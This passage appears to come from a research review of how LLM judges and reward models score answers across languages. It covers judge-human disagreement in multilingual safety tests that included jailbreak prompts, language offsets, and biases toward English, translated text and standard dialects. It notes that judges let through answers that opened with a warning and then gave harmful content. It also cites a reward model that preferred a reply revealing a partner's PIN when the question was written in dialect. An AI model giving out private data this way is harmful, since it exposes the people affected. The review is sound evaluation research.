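The broadest comparison of one judge with people comes from government AI safety institutes and similar offices, including those of Singapore, Japan, Canada, France and Kenya. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes their test, run in the period up to February 2025. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, as well as jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. A third model, unnamed in the report, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People then labelled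 the answers too.

| Language of the prompts | Judge and human disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less each |

The judge disagreed with people almost four times as often in Japanese as in Swahili, or more, even though far more text is available in Japanese. That doesn't fit well with an earlier summary of the test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which stressed the problems in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A shortage of training data may still explain part of the result for Telugu.

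The Japanese team's breakdown suggests another cause. It covers 800 answers, 400 from each model, to one of the three sets of prompts. The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 218 of them, and 159 of those disagreements were about whether an answer counted as a refusal. They agreed on whether the answer was acceptable 90% of the time for one model and 95% for the other.

Vij and colleagues note that answers in Japanese, French, Korean and Farsi tend to avoid blunt refusals, which speakers might find impolite. All four languages are in the upper part of the table. In Farsi, the judge usually missed a refusal unless it came at the start of the answer. In French, it agreed with people about acceptability 97% of the time but disagreed about refusals in 8% of answers to two of the three sets of prompts. Some of the gap between languages may therefore reflect how their speakers refuse, but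 this is an inference from separate country reports that did not test it directly.

The more dangerous errors were rarer. In the Japanese breakdown, people found 111 answers unacceptable and the judge missed 59 of them. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. Kappa for acceptability was 0.62 for the first model and 0.52 for the second, although percentage agreement was higher for the second. The second model gave fewer unacceptable answers, so a judge could agree with people more often by chance.

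Across languages, including English, disagreements most often arose from answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers, which looks more like a failure to apply the rubric than a failure to read the language.

The ten rates also don't cleanly measure the judge's competence in ten languages, because the table sorts answers by the language of the prompt and the models often replied in another language. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Another answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin, so the judge read little Telugu or Cantonese when assessing these two models.

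The prompts differed between languages too. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them, but the Cantonese set had no jailbreaks. Many languages had only one annotator, whose strictness could raise or lower the rate for that language. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them agree with the judge more often.

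### Closer agreement in other studies

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that a judge agreed fairly well with people in twelve South Asian languages. Ten models each answered 500 prompts per language on subjects such as caste, religion and health, and GPT-4o labelled the answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of the 60,000 answers.

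Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators averaged 0.63, ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. With about 250 checked answers per language, each language's figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so most of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than they agreed with the judge, with a kappa of 0.67. Kappa varied at least as much by type of prompt as by language, from 0.56 on deliberately tricky prompts to 0.71 on requests for harmful instructions.

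Telugu's kappa of 0.63 here probably doesn't reflect closer agreement than the 15% disagreement in the institutes' test. If both the judge and the annotators used the four labels in the proportions GPT-4o used overall, a kappa of 0.63 means they disagreed on about 24% of answers. The two studies used different labels and prompts, so the figures don't show that either judge was better at Telugu.

*IndicSafe* also reports that only 12.8% of prompts got the same safety label in every language. The models wrote a new answer in each language, and some answers really were safer than others, so this figure does not measure the judge's consistency. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined 400 answers, they found that the judge, GPT-4o, had labelled 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe. The study has no English comparison, so it can't show how many of these errors come from a competence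 gap.

Studies from late 2026 report higher agreement with newer judges, though on different tasks. In *RegioZH* (2026), which tested models' understanding of regional varieties of Chinese, a majority vote of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed with people at a kappa of 0.79 on explanations of regional terms and 0.74 on types of error, each measured on 100 items. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports kappas of about 0.8 between judges and people on whether models had solved riddles from different communities. This was close to the agreement between people, which ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Deciding whether an answer solves a riddle is probably easier than deciding whether a long reply is safe, so these results are weak evidence about the health assistant.

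A judge can have a good kappa with people and still err mostly in one direction. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether responses fitted a documented cultural norm, and their agreement with people gave kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. In about 86% of the disagreements, the judge was stricter than the people. People accepted 59% of the responses, while the judges accepted about 49%. The institutes' judge was more lenient than people in Japanese, so a team can't assume that judges are generally too strict or too lenient. It needs to check the disagreements in both directions, which takes no more labels than calculating kappa.

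### When people disagree with one another

In Chung and Freienthal's study, three native speakers rated 100 Estonian conversations and agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency. This is again partly because kappa tends to be lower when one label is very common, and about 84% of the conversations counted as coherent. But the four Korean reviewers in the institutes' test also disagreed often, and one reviewer sometimes gave a different answer the second time. Reviewers occasionally changed their minds after seeing the judge's output, which may have corrected some mistakes but also makes the human labels less useful as an independent check.

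In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed on 27% of the answers where two LLM judges disagreed, over eight times the rate where the judges agreed. A team could therefore start human review with the answers that judges disagree on. This may not work for every task, since Cong and colleagues found hardly any overlap between the news summaries that were hard for people to score and those that were hard for LLMs.

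A judge and a human annotator can disagree without either being careless. The Cantonese annotator in the institutes' test applied Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016. A prompt meant to elicit copyright infringement was therefore harmless in Canada, though it might not be elsewhere. A judge that disagreed with this annotator could have been correct under another country's law.

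Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of disagreement in *Jury Duty*. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans and fresh, reliable meals to many people in China. The researchers generated 626 images of food, clothing and buildings from the two countries. Five annotators from the United States and five from mainland China answered a question about each image on a 1–5 scale.

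Each group was consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese annotators. The customary minimums are 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. But the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on a typical image. The groups agreed about which country an image came from, so their disagreement wasn't simply a failure to recognise it. Lee and colleagues chose many of the items because the groups disagreed about them, so these figures don't measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

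Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, then rated the same images. Their ratings differed from the American group's by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese group's by 1.03. Much of this gap comes from leniency rather than Chinese tastes. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and the Chinese group rated many of the disputed images more generously than the American group did, which brought the models' ratings closer to the Chinese group's.

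Leniency did not explain everything. Telling the models to answer as an American moved their ratings in the expected direction, but on images of China five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese group. Changing the prompt's language made little difference.

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each group separately. Averaging the groups' scores would be misleading for a judge with central tendency. If Americans give an image 1 and Chinese annotators give it 5, the average is 3, and a judge that gives everything a 3 matches it exactly, although neither group gave that score. The same could happen to a team that averages scores from Yoruba speakers with different regional norms, so it should record who gave each score.

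## Why the same answer gets different scores in different languages

The most detailed study of language offsets found that judges and reward models tended to score the same answer higher in languages with less text. The opening example went the other way, with a health answer scoring 5 in English and its Yoruba translation scoring 3. Other studies' results also seem to conflict with this finding, partly because they tested answers of different quality.

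### Higher scores in languages with less text

Ej Zhou and colleagues used the answer pairs from M-RewardBench and their English originals, which together cover 23 languages. To compare scores for single answers, they used only the worse answer from each pair, because the better answers' scores clustered near the top of the scale. Each model scored about 400 answers per language, split equally among ordinary chat, "chat-hard" questions (where the worse answer is often superficially attractive), reasoning and safety.

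The four prompted judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B. The prompt asked for a whole number from 1 to 5 but didn't define the scores, so each judge had to use its own standard. Averaged over the four judges, the same answers scored 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The next highest language after Hindi was Greek, at 3.51, so Hindi accounts for much of that half-point range. A single judge's scores sometimes differed by more than a point between languages. On ordinary chat, for example, M-Prometheus averaged 3.75 in Hindi and 2.59 in Italian.

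The four reward models showed a clearer pattern, in which languages with less text in Common Crawl tended to score higher. The rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81. Greek scored highest and English lowest. Indonesian was among the exceptions, scoring below German, French and Spanish despite having less text.

Models often gave the same languages their highest and lowest scores, but the size of each shift differed. The correlation between two reward models' language averages was 0.59 when both were built on the same Llama model, and close to zero for some other pairs. M-Prometheus, the only judge trained specifically for multilingual judging, reversed the pattern on safety, averaging 2.43 in English but 1.76 in Hebrew and 1.67 in Arabic, its two lowest scores. An offset measured on one judge would therefore correct another judge's scores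 poorly.

Ej Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on safety and chat-hard answers with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, both released in April 2025. The highest and lowest language averages differed by about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini. For Qwen3-32B, which reasoned before scoring, they differed by 0.71 on chat-hard and 1.28 on safety. The rank correlations with resource level ranged from −0.58 to −0.73. Much stronger judges are available in late 2026, and their offsets may differ.

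The lower-resource languages in this study were ones like Greek, Hebrew and Hindi, which all have far more text than Yoruba. The trend may not hold in languages that a judge can barely read.

### Why pairwise accuracy can't detect an offset

Suppose a judge adds half a point to everything in Hindi. A good answer that scores 4.0 in English gets 4.5, and a bad one that scores 2.5 gets 3.0. The good answer still wins by 1.5 points, because the offset cancels:

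(quality A + offset) − (quality B + offset) = quality A − quality B

The offset doesn't change pairwise accuracy, however large it is. But a filter that accepts scores above 2.8 will pass the bad answer in Hindi and reject it in English.

Ej Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by setting one threshold for all languages at the median score, so that about half of all answers passed. On safety, the reward model Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B picked the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. Yet 23% of the answers passed in English and 67% in Ukrainian. In one case, the question was why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer treated that premise as true. It failed in English with a score of −4.51, but its Ukrainian translation passed with 3.57.

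Each of these was the worse answer in its pair, but not necessarily a harmful one. Some safety questions only look dangerous, and the worse answer to those may be a needless refusal. Averaged over the four reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates ranged from 20 percentage points on reasoning to 43 on chat-hard.

The paper's summary reports pairwise accuracy above 90%, but most of its results are lower. On chat and safety together, only one of the eight models averaged more than 90% across languages, and the others averaged between 80% and 88.5%. The reward model URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B got 97% of English chat pairs right but only 56% of Hebrew ones. The figures count ties as correct, which helps judges limited to five scores. Shifting every score in a language by the same amount can't lower accuracy, so these models must also have been worse at telling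 good answers from bad in some languages.

### Does uncertainty raise scores?

Ej Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model grades more leniently in languages where it is less certain what good text looks like. To test this, they measured how surprising each answer was to the language model underlying each reward model. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the language model assigns to it, given the text before it. The sum over all tokens in an answer is the answer's negative log-likelihood.

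They used this total instead of the average per token because the same meaning can take more tokens in one language than in another. Suppose an English word is one token with a probability of 0.1, which gives a surprise of 2.3. If its Yoruba equivalent splits into three tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, the total is 6.9 but the average is still 2.3. In the study, the total for URM's underlying model was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English (9,441 against 3,603), while the average per token was almost the same (33.97 against 33.52).

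When the reward models were pooled, languages with higher total surprise also had higher scores (rank correlation 0.81). But average surprise per token hardly varied between languages, so total surprise was close to a count of tokens. Dividing the total by the average per token gives roughly 278 tokens for a typical Hebrew answer and 107 for the same answer in English. The reward models may therefore have favoured text that splits into more tokens, whether or not they were uncertain about it, though this is an inference from the published averages.

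Those averages are also suspiciously large. A model that gave equal probability to each of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would have an average surprise of about 12, so a working model shouldn't average more than 30. The calculation may contain an error or an unreported scaling step.

A test that doesn't use token probabilities gives better support. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B to judge each answer five times, with written reasoning, and measured how much the five judgements differed in meaning. Languages with more varied judgements tended to have higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

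To find out whether uncertainty explained the whole language effect, they predicted the reward models' scores from total surprise alone, from language alone, and from both. If language affected scores only through surprise, adding it to the first prediction would make no difference. It improved the prediction significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category. These three examples show the share of the variation in scores that each prediction explained:

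| Reward model and category | Surprise alone | Language alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-LLaMA, chat-hard | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen, reasoning | 21.9% | 0.7% | 24.6% |
| URM, safety (the one exception) | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% |

If surprise itself raised scores, the more surprising answers within each language should also score higher. With URM, they did in all 23 languages on safety, but they scored lower in all 23 on chat-hard. Longer answers also have higher total surprise, so these results partly reflect how the model treats length. Uncertainty is probably related to the offsets, but this evidence doesn't establish that it causes them.

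### Subtracting the offset

The simplest correction is to estimate each language's offset and subtract it:

offset = average score in that language − average score across all languages

Adjusting each language's scores by a fixed amount has the same effect as giving each language its own threshold. If Hindi scores are half a point too high, a team can lower them by half a point or raise the Hindi threshold by the same amount.

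Ej Zhou and colleagues applied the correction to the four reward models. The correction always makes the language averages identical, so a better test is how many answers passed in each language. The gap between the most and least accepted languages fell from an average of 33.4 percentage points to 11.6, and the mean reduction over the 16 combinations of model and category was 60.9%. They estimated the offsets from the same scores they then corrected, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new answers.

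Each combination had only 100 answers per language, so the remaining gap amounts to about a dozen answers and may be partly due to chance. But some of it comes from differences that can't be corrected with a single number. After the correction, the spread of scores in Persian, Turkish and Hindi was still about a fifth narrower than in English. If two languages have the same average but different spreads, a strict threshold will accept more answers in the language with the wider spread. About 19% of the remaining variation came from particular answers that scored unusually high or low in particular languages.

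Using a separate threshold for each language also requires identifying the language correctly. The researchers put Hindi content inside English sentences, and a common language-detection tool labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. Skywork-LLaMA's median safety score was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi, so the mislabelled prompts were held to a much lower threshold, and about 75% of them passed instead of the intended 50%.

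The correction also needs parallel answers. If a team subtracted the average score of its assistant's ordinary Yoruba answers, it would remove any real difference in quality along with the offset, because scores alone can't separate the two.

### Studies that seem to disagree

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, also found inflated scores, but by comparing a judge's ratings with people's instead of comparing translations. GPT-4 rated about 7,400 texts in nine languages, all written by an application that also ran on GPT-4. Three people had already rated each text. The scale for fluency, content and task completion ran from 0 to 2.

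GPT-4 usually gave a score of 2, even when people disagreed with each other or scored the text lower. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, people disagreed on about 26% of the texts, and GPT-4 almost never gave those texts a 0 or 1. Its agreement with people was nearly perfect in English (a weighted F1 of 0.97) but lower in Japanese (0.78), where people agreed with each other at 0.91.

The texts differed between languages and people liked most of them, so the study can't give a precise offset for each language. GPT-4 may also have favoured text from its own model. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026), the survey of 33 papers described earlier, cites the study when discussing unreliable judges in low-resource languages. But Hada and colleagues tested only languages in class 4 or 5 of the 2020 resource scale, none of which is low-resource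 by the survey's definition.

Fu and Liu's published average scores combine all languages, so they don't show which languages the judges scored lower. Some researchers still cite the paper for the opposite pattern, lower scores in lower-resource languages. The test also couldn't have found leniency, because the judges scored only correct reference answers, where mistakes can only lower the score.

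In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that the evaluator was generous on average, although the paper is also cited as evidence of lower scores. They used 500 prompts and wrote answers intended to deserve each score from 1 to 5, then translated them into Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. When the evaluator missed the intended score, it usually scored too high, whether it was off by one point or more. They don't report whether this generosity varied by language.

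GPT-4o's agreement with the intended scores was only slightly lower in Telugu than in German (a weighted kappa of 0.61 against 0.66), so it probably didn't score the same answer much higher or lower in one language than in the other. However, it had an English reference answer to compare against, which a judge often lacks in practice.

Son and colleagues tested good and bad answers together and found that the gap between their scores narrowed in lower-resource languages, because coherent reading exercises tended to lose points while scrambled ones tended to gain them. One of the models they plotted was Skywork-LLaMA, the reward model that Ej Zhou and colleagues found very lenient in Ukrainian.

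| Study | Answers scored | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ej Zhou and colleagues | The worse answer in each pair | Higher scores in lower-resource languages |
| Hada and colleagues | Mostly good texts, different in each language | GPT-4 scored higher than people |
| Fu and Liu | Reference answers | Inconsistent scores, with no direction by language |
| Doddapaneni and colleagues | Answers written to deserve scores from 1 to 5 | Generous scores overall, with no direction by language |
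| Son and colleagues | Good and bad reading exercises | Good ones scored lower and bad ones higher as resources fell |

### Testing central tendency

Central tendency could explain several of these results at once. Suppose a judge scores perfectly in English, but in a language it reads poorly its scores move towards 3.5:

score = 3.5 + 0.4 × (true quality − 3.5)

In an invented example, a judge gives 4.1 to an answer that deserves a 5 and 2.5 to one that deserves a 1. This judge looks harsh when tested on excellent answers and lenient when tested on poor ones. If the test answers deserve 4.5 on average, its mean score is 0.6 points too low, and if they deserve 2.5, it is 0.6 points too high. Applying this example to these studies is an inference.

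Central tendency fits the results of Son and colleagues well, and it could explain why Ej Zhou and colleagues, who scored only the worse answers, found leniency. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4 gave so many top scores to texts that people rated lower, since a judge that favors the middle of the scale should avoid the top.

Ej Zhou and colleagues publish averages for each category, which allow a further check. The reward models' scores below are standardised, so they can be negative.

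| Category | Judges: English | Judges: Hindi | Reward models: English | Reward models: Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.72 | 4.14 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 3.37 | 3.70 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Chat-hard | 3.33 | 4.08 | −0.82 | 0.48 |
| Safety | 2.59 | 2.91 | −2.15 | −1.02 |

The prompted judges must have been more lenient in Hindi, whether or not they also showed central tendency. Their average scores were higher in Hindi than in English in every category, and the increase was about the same for chat, which had the highest English average, as for safety, which had the lowest. The chat average rose from 3.72 to 4.14, whereas central tendency alone would have lowered it towards 3.5.

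The reward models seem to show both central tendency and leniency. Their Hindi averages were also higher in every category, but the increase was much larger in the two categories with the lowest English scores, and the Hindi scores were less spread out than the English ones.

Another possible explanation is that a judge starts from a favourable score and lowers it when it detects a fault. A judge that is weak in a language will detect fewer faults. That would explain why the prompted judges' scores rose most on chat-hard, where the faults are easy to miss. Hada and colleagues found something similar when they shuffled 10% of the words in each text. On one writing task, GPT-4 never lowered its fluency score for a shuffled text in Chinese or Japanese. They suggest that flexible word order may be one reason, though this is less convincing for Chinese, whose word order is fairly fixed.

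The three explanations make different predictions about excellent answers:

| Explanation | Poor answers | Excellent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant leniency | Score higher | Score higher |
| Central tendency | Score higher | Score lower |
| Missed faults | Score higher | Score about the same |

All three explanations predict higher scores for poor answers, so those scores alone can't distinguish between them. Ej Zhou and colleagues must also have scored the better answers, since they needed those scores to calculate pairwise accuracy. Publishing the better answers' average score in each language would allow a useful test, although the upper limit of the scale could hide some of the leniency.

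### Translation, instructions and the choice of judge

Translation could also explain the score differences. Ej Zhou and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as professionally translated by people, but Gureja and colleagues, who built it, used Google Translate. Bad translation would normally lower a score, so it doesn't easily explain higher scores in Hindi or Greek. But it could raise the score of a poor answer by making its mistakes less obvious or its harmful wording milder. To prevent this, Doddapaneni and colleagues told their human checkers to make sure that translation preserved the errors in low-scoring answers.

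The language of the instructions is another possible cause. Ej Zhou and colleagues translated both the instructions and the answers for the prompted judges, so they can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. Translating the instructions alone can change a judge's scores a lot, as the Yoruba results at the start showed. But the reward models showed an even clearer pattern without any scoring instructions, so the instructions can't explain the whole pattern.

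The choice of judge may matter more than the language. Mehrabi and colleagues found that, for question answering, the judge was associated with 25% of the variation in scores and the language with about 1%. For summaries, the figures were 44% and 3%. In both tasks the judges scored human-written references, and most answers to questions scored close to 5, which left little room for language to make a difference.

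For translation, language seemed to account for 33% of the variation. The figure fell to 3% without the one dataset of machine translations, whose quality really did vary between languages, so differences in translation quality probably explain most of the apparent effect of language.

### When the direction can be predicted

The evidence best supports the prediction that a judge will score a poor answer too high in a language it commands less well. Ej Zhou et al. and Son et al. both found this with parallel answers, and it follows from all three explanations. It is still only a tendency, as M-Prometheus showed with Hebrew and Arabic. If the health assistant's filter uses a single threshold, it is therefore more likely to let bad advice through in Yoruba than in English.

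It is less certain whether excellent answers gain or lose points. Son and colleagues found that these answers lost points, but the study used simple exercises and judges from 2024. The average score for a mixture of good and bad answers could rise or fall, depending on the mixture and the judge.

The Yoruba answer that scored 3 could therefore be an excellent answer that the judge marked down, or a bad translation that it marked up. The team could learn more by having the judge score a Yoruba answer that a reader knows to be bad. If that answer also gets a 3, the judge probably can't tell good Yoruba answers from bad ones, and subtracting an offset won't help.

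## Preferences for English, translated and standard-sounding text

A language offset cancels out when a judge compares two answers in the same language, but it can change which answer wins when one is in English and the other in Yoruba. A judge may also favour one of two Yoruba answers because it reads like translated English or sounds more standard, which can change the result too.

### When the two answers are in different languages

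Mixed-language pairs arise because models don't always reply in the user's language, as the safety institutes found with Telugu. Suppose the grandmother asks in Yoruba about the fever, and the health assistant drafts replies in Yoruba and English. A judge that favours English may pick the reply she can't read.

*Fairness or Fluency?* tested such pairs with the same seven judges and the same exam questions as in its same-language test. One answer was in English and the other in one of 14 languages, which gives four set-ups:

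| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | Other language |
| English | Other language | English |
| Other language | English | Other language |
| Other language | Other language | English |

The prompt included an instruction to ignore the language of the answers. Six judges compared the answers in every pair in both orders. GPT-5.1 compared them in only one order, to save money, so its results may partly reflect a preference for the first or second answer shown.

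For each question language, Xiaolin Zhou and colleagues calculated:

preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% of the time when the Yoruba answer is correct. Its preference for English is the difference between these, 20 percentage points. If each language is correct in half the pairs, the judge chooses English in 90% of the first half and 30% of the second, or 60% of all pairs. A judge that made as many mistakes in favor of English as in favor of Yoruba would have a preference of zero, however inaccurate it was.

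When the question was in English, the judges mostly preferred the English answer. For questions in other languages, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always preferred the English answer, M-Prometheus 14B almost always preferred the answer in the language of the question, and Prometheus 2 8x7B's preference depended on the language.

These results probably mix a preference for English with a preference for answers in the question's language. Both favour the English answer when the question is in English, but when it is in Yoruba, the second favours the Yoruba answer. If the two preferences add up, a judge that favours the English answer by 30 points on English questions and by −10 on Yoruba ones has a preference of 10 points for English (the average) and 20 points for matching answers (half the difference). The study calls the average the "answer effect", and it was positive for most judges and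 languages. The test also counts a preference for matching answers as an error, though it would usually be welcome in a health assistant.

Putting the question in French or Portuguese made every judge more accurate on mixed pairs, perhaps because the preference for answers in the question's language then offset some of the preference for English.

A judge that can't read Yoruba could still compare an English answer with a Yoruba one without favoring English. It could choose the English answer when that is right and the Yoruba answer when the English is wrong. The preference for English therefore seems to come from what a judge does when it is unsure about the English answer. For the same reason, pairs that mix the two languages are a poor test of whether a judge can read Yoruba.

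Ej Zhou and colleagues found that judges tended to score the same poor answer higher in languages with less text, which would favour the answer that isn't in English. Their study and this one share two judges, Aya Expanse and M-Prometheus, but use different answers and tasks. A judge that is generous to Hindi when scoring single answers therefore might not choose Hindi over English in a pair.

### How much of the preference is familiarity

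Earlier research found that LLM judges tend to prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the judge model. English answers are often more predictable, so a preference for English might only be a preference for predictable text.

An exam option can also have high perplexity for a model just because the model would have phrased it differently. To reduce this problem, Xiaolin Zhou and colleagues had each judge answer the question freely, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite both options in that judge's style. They measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. They also used GPT-5 to remove questions such as "Which of the following is true?", which nobody can answer without the options.

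One study measured the strength of a judge's preference by how much more probable the reply "1" was than the reply "2". For M-Prometheus on English and Chinese answers, the correlation between this preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

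The researchers then compared two regressions:

preference = constant + slope × difference in log perplexity

preference = constant + slope × difference in log perplexity + a term for each language

The extra terms improved the prediction, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese, so language also matters in ways that perplexity does not capture.

Unfamiliarity may still explain part of this language effect. The researchers note that errors in measuring perplexity would make perplexity look less important and language more important. Perplexity is also based on an average over tokens, and such averages barely differed between languages in Ej Zhou and colleagues' study. Perplexity might therefore miss much of what makes Yoruba unfamiliar, though this is an inference from a different study.

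### Do judges prefer translated text?

Translation leaves traces in a text, such as word order carried over from the source language. Linguists call such text translationese. A Yoruba answer in translationese can be accurate and still sound foreign.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested whether judges prefer it. They chose ten high-, ten medium- and ten low-resource languages from Belebele, a collection of reading exercises in 122 language varieties, and used 200 items in each. They made a second version of each text by back-translation, in which a program translates a text into another language and then back again. The two versions differed in length by no more than 5%, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. They defined the severity of the bias as:

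severity = pairs where the judge chose the machine version both times ÷ pairs where it made the same choice both times

Suppose a judge makes the same choice in both orders for 150 of 200 pairs, and picks the machine version in 60 of those 150. Its severity is 60/150, or 0.4. A judge with no preference would get 0.5, so this one prefers the human version. The formula drops every pair in which the verdict changed with the order. A judge that reads a language badly may change its verdict often, and its severity would then be based on few pairs.

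GPT-4o's severity was lowest in high-resource languages and clearly higher in low-resource ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards machine translation over human-authored text. But Belebele has the same passages in every language, so at most one version of each can be the original, and they acknowledge in the appendix that the human text may be a "high-quality translated reference". So in most of the 30 languages, the judge was probably comparing a machine translation with a human one. The result doesn't show that judges prefer translated text to native writing, and the preference for machine translation could be stronger or weaker if the human text had no traces of translation.

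The researchers also used Aya, a set of instructions with replies, and XL-Sum, a set of news summaries. These are not parallel collections, so their human texts are more likely to be original writing. However, the detailed results come from a version of the test in which the rejected text also contains an inserted error. For example, one Chinese answer advises eating oil in moderation to avoid too much fat, and its altered version advises eating oil in moderation to promote fat intake.

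This table shows how often a judge chose the faulty text, counting only the pairs where it made the same choice both times. Each cell compares ordinary fine-tuning with DIBJudge, Zhang and colleagues' method. The averages are calculated from the figures for each language.

| Test set | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 10.3% → 4.3% | 13.8% → 5.5% | 26.6% → 16.4% |
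| Belebele | 7.4% → 1.2% | 8.5% → 1.3% | 11.7% → 9.7% |
| XL-Sum | 8.6% → 2.2% | 11.0% → 1.2% | 16.8% → 6.9% |

The judges preferred the human text in every language. With ordinary fine-tuning, this preference was weakest in Zulu and Yoruba, where they chose the faulty Aya answer 46% and 45% of the time. A judge that missed the inserted error would choose the faulty answer about half the time. In the paper's printed examples from Aya and XL-Sum, the faulty text differs from the human text only in the inserted error, so it contains no extra translationese for a judge to prefer. These figures may therefore reflect poor comprehension more than a preference for translated text.

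### Two proposed causes and a retrained judge

Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges confuse quality with closeness to English and with predictability. They measured closeness by comparing a model's internal representation of each text with its average representation of English text. They measured predictability by how well a model could predict the text from its English translation. Judges preferred the machine version more often when it was closer to English than the human version, and when it was more predictable.

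Both results are correlations. A good machine translation is probably more predictable than a garbled one, and a fair judge would also prefer it more often. The evidence on closeness to English is also inconsistent, because an appendix describes the measure differently and reports the opposite relationship.

The researchers think exposure to translated text in training may strengthen the bias. But *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that models wrote less translationese in Greek and Pashto than in Spanish and German. It offers one possible explanation, that models see less translated text in those first two languages. If so, exposure to translations can't easily explain why severity is highest in low-resource languages. Pashto had the highest severity of any language in the Belebele test with inserted errors.

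DIBJudge tries to remove the two cues during training. A small model turns the input into two separate representations. The judge, a version of Qwen3, learns to reach its verdict from one of them, while the other collects information about closeness to English and predictability. Training minimises four quantities at once:

loss = verdict errors + β × information kept for judging + γ × failure to collect the unwanted cues + λ × overlap between the two representations

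The weights β, γ and λ set how much each goal counts. The judge doesn't use the second representation when it scores texts.

The 8-billion-parameter DIBJudge was right on 91.4% of M-RewardBench pairs and 87.5% of MM-Eval pairs, compared with 88.6% and 85.3% for mR3, a judge built on the same model and trained on the same data. DIBJudge was also less biased towards long answers and its own writing. Translationese bias fell by the smallest proportion in low-resource languages on all three test sets, although Zhang and colleagues write that it fell most there. On Belebele, its severity fell by 84% in high-resource languages and 17% in low-resource ones.

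To check whether the two representations were separate, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell human from machine text. It was right 96% of the time with the collected cues, but only 50% of the time with the representation the judge uses, which is no better than guessing. A judge that can't tell human from machine text should choose between equally accurate versions at random, with a severity near 0.5. DIBJudge's much lower figures therefore probably come from detecting the inserted errors. It may judge accuracy better but no longer detect translationese, which would suit a team checking medical facts but not one trying to make its assistant's Yoruba sound natural. This is an inference, and a more complex classifier might still find a difference.

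### Dialects and informal writing

The most direct evidence on dialects comes from *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 reward models on African American English. The study used rules to convert 1,843 pairs from RewardBench into the dialect, changing both grammar and spelling. All the models were less accurate on the converted pairs, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model chose a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred a reply that gave out a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

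All 17 models also gave converted answers lower scores than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, nine models preferred the African American English version, six preferred mainstream English and two showed no significant preference.

The models may penalize converted text partly because it is unnatural. Reviewers who spoke the dialect gave the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one converted reply contains "uploat" for "upload". The human-written pairs don't settle whether this explains the penalty. They were mostly social media posts, which the models scored with no accompanying question. The dialect version was also the original and the mainstream one a rewrite, so a model might have preferred the dialect version only because it was the original.

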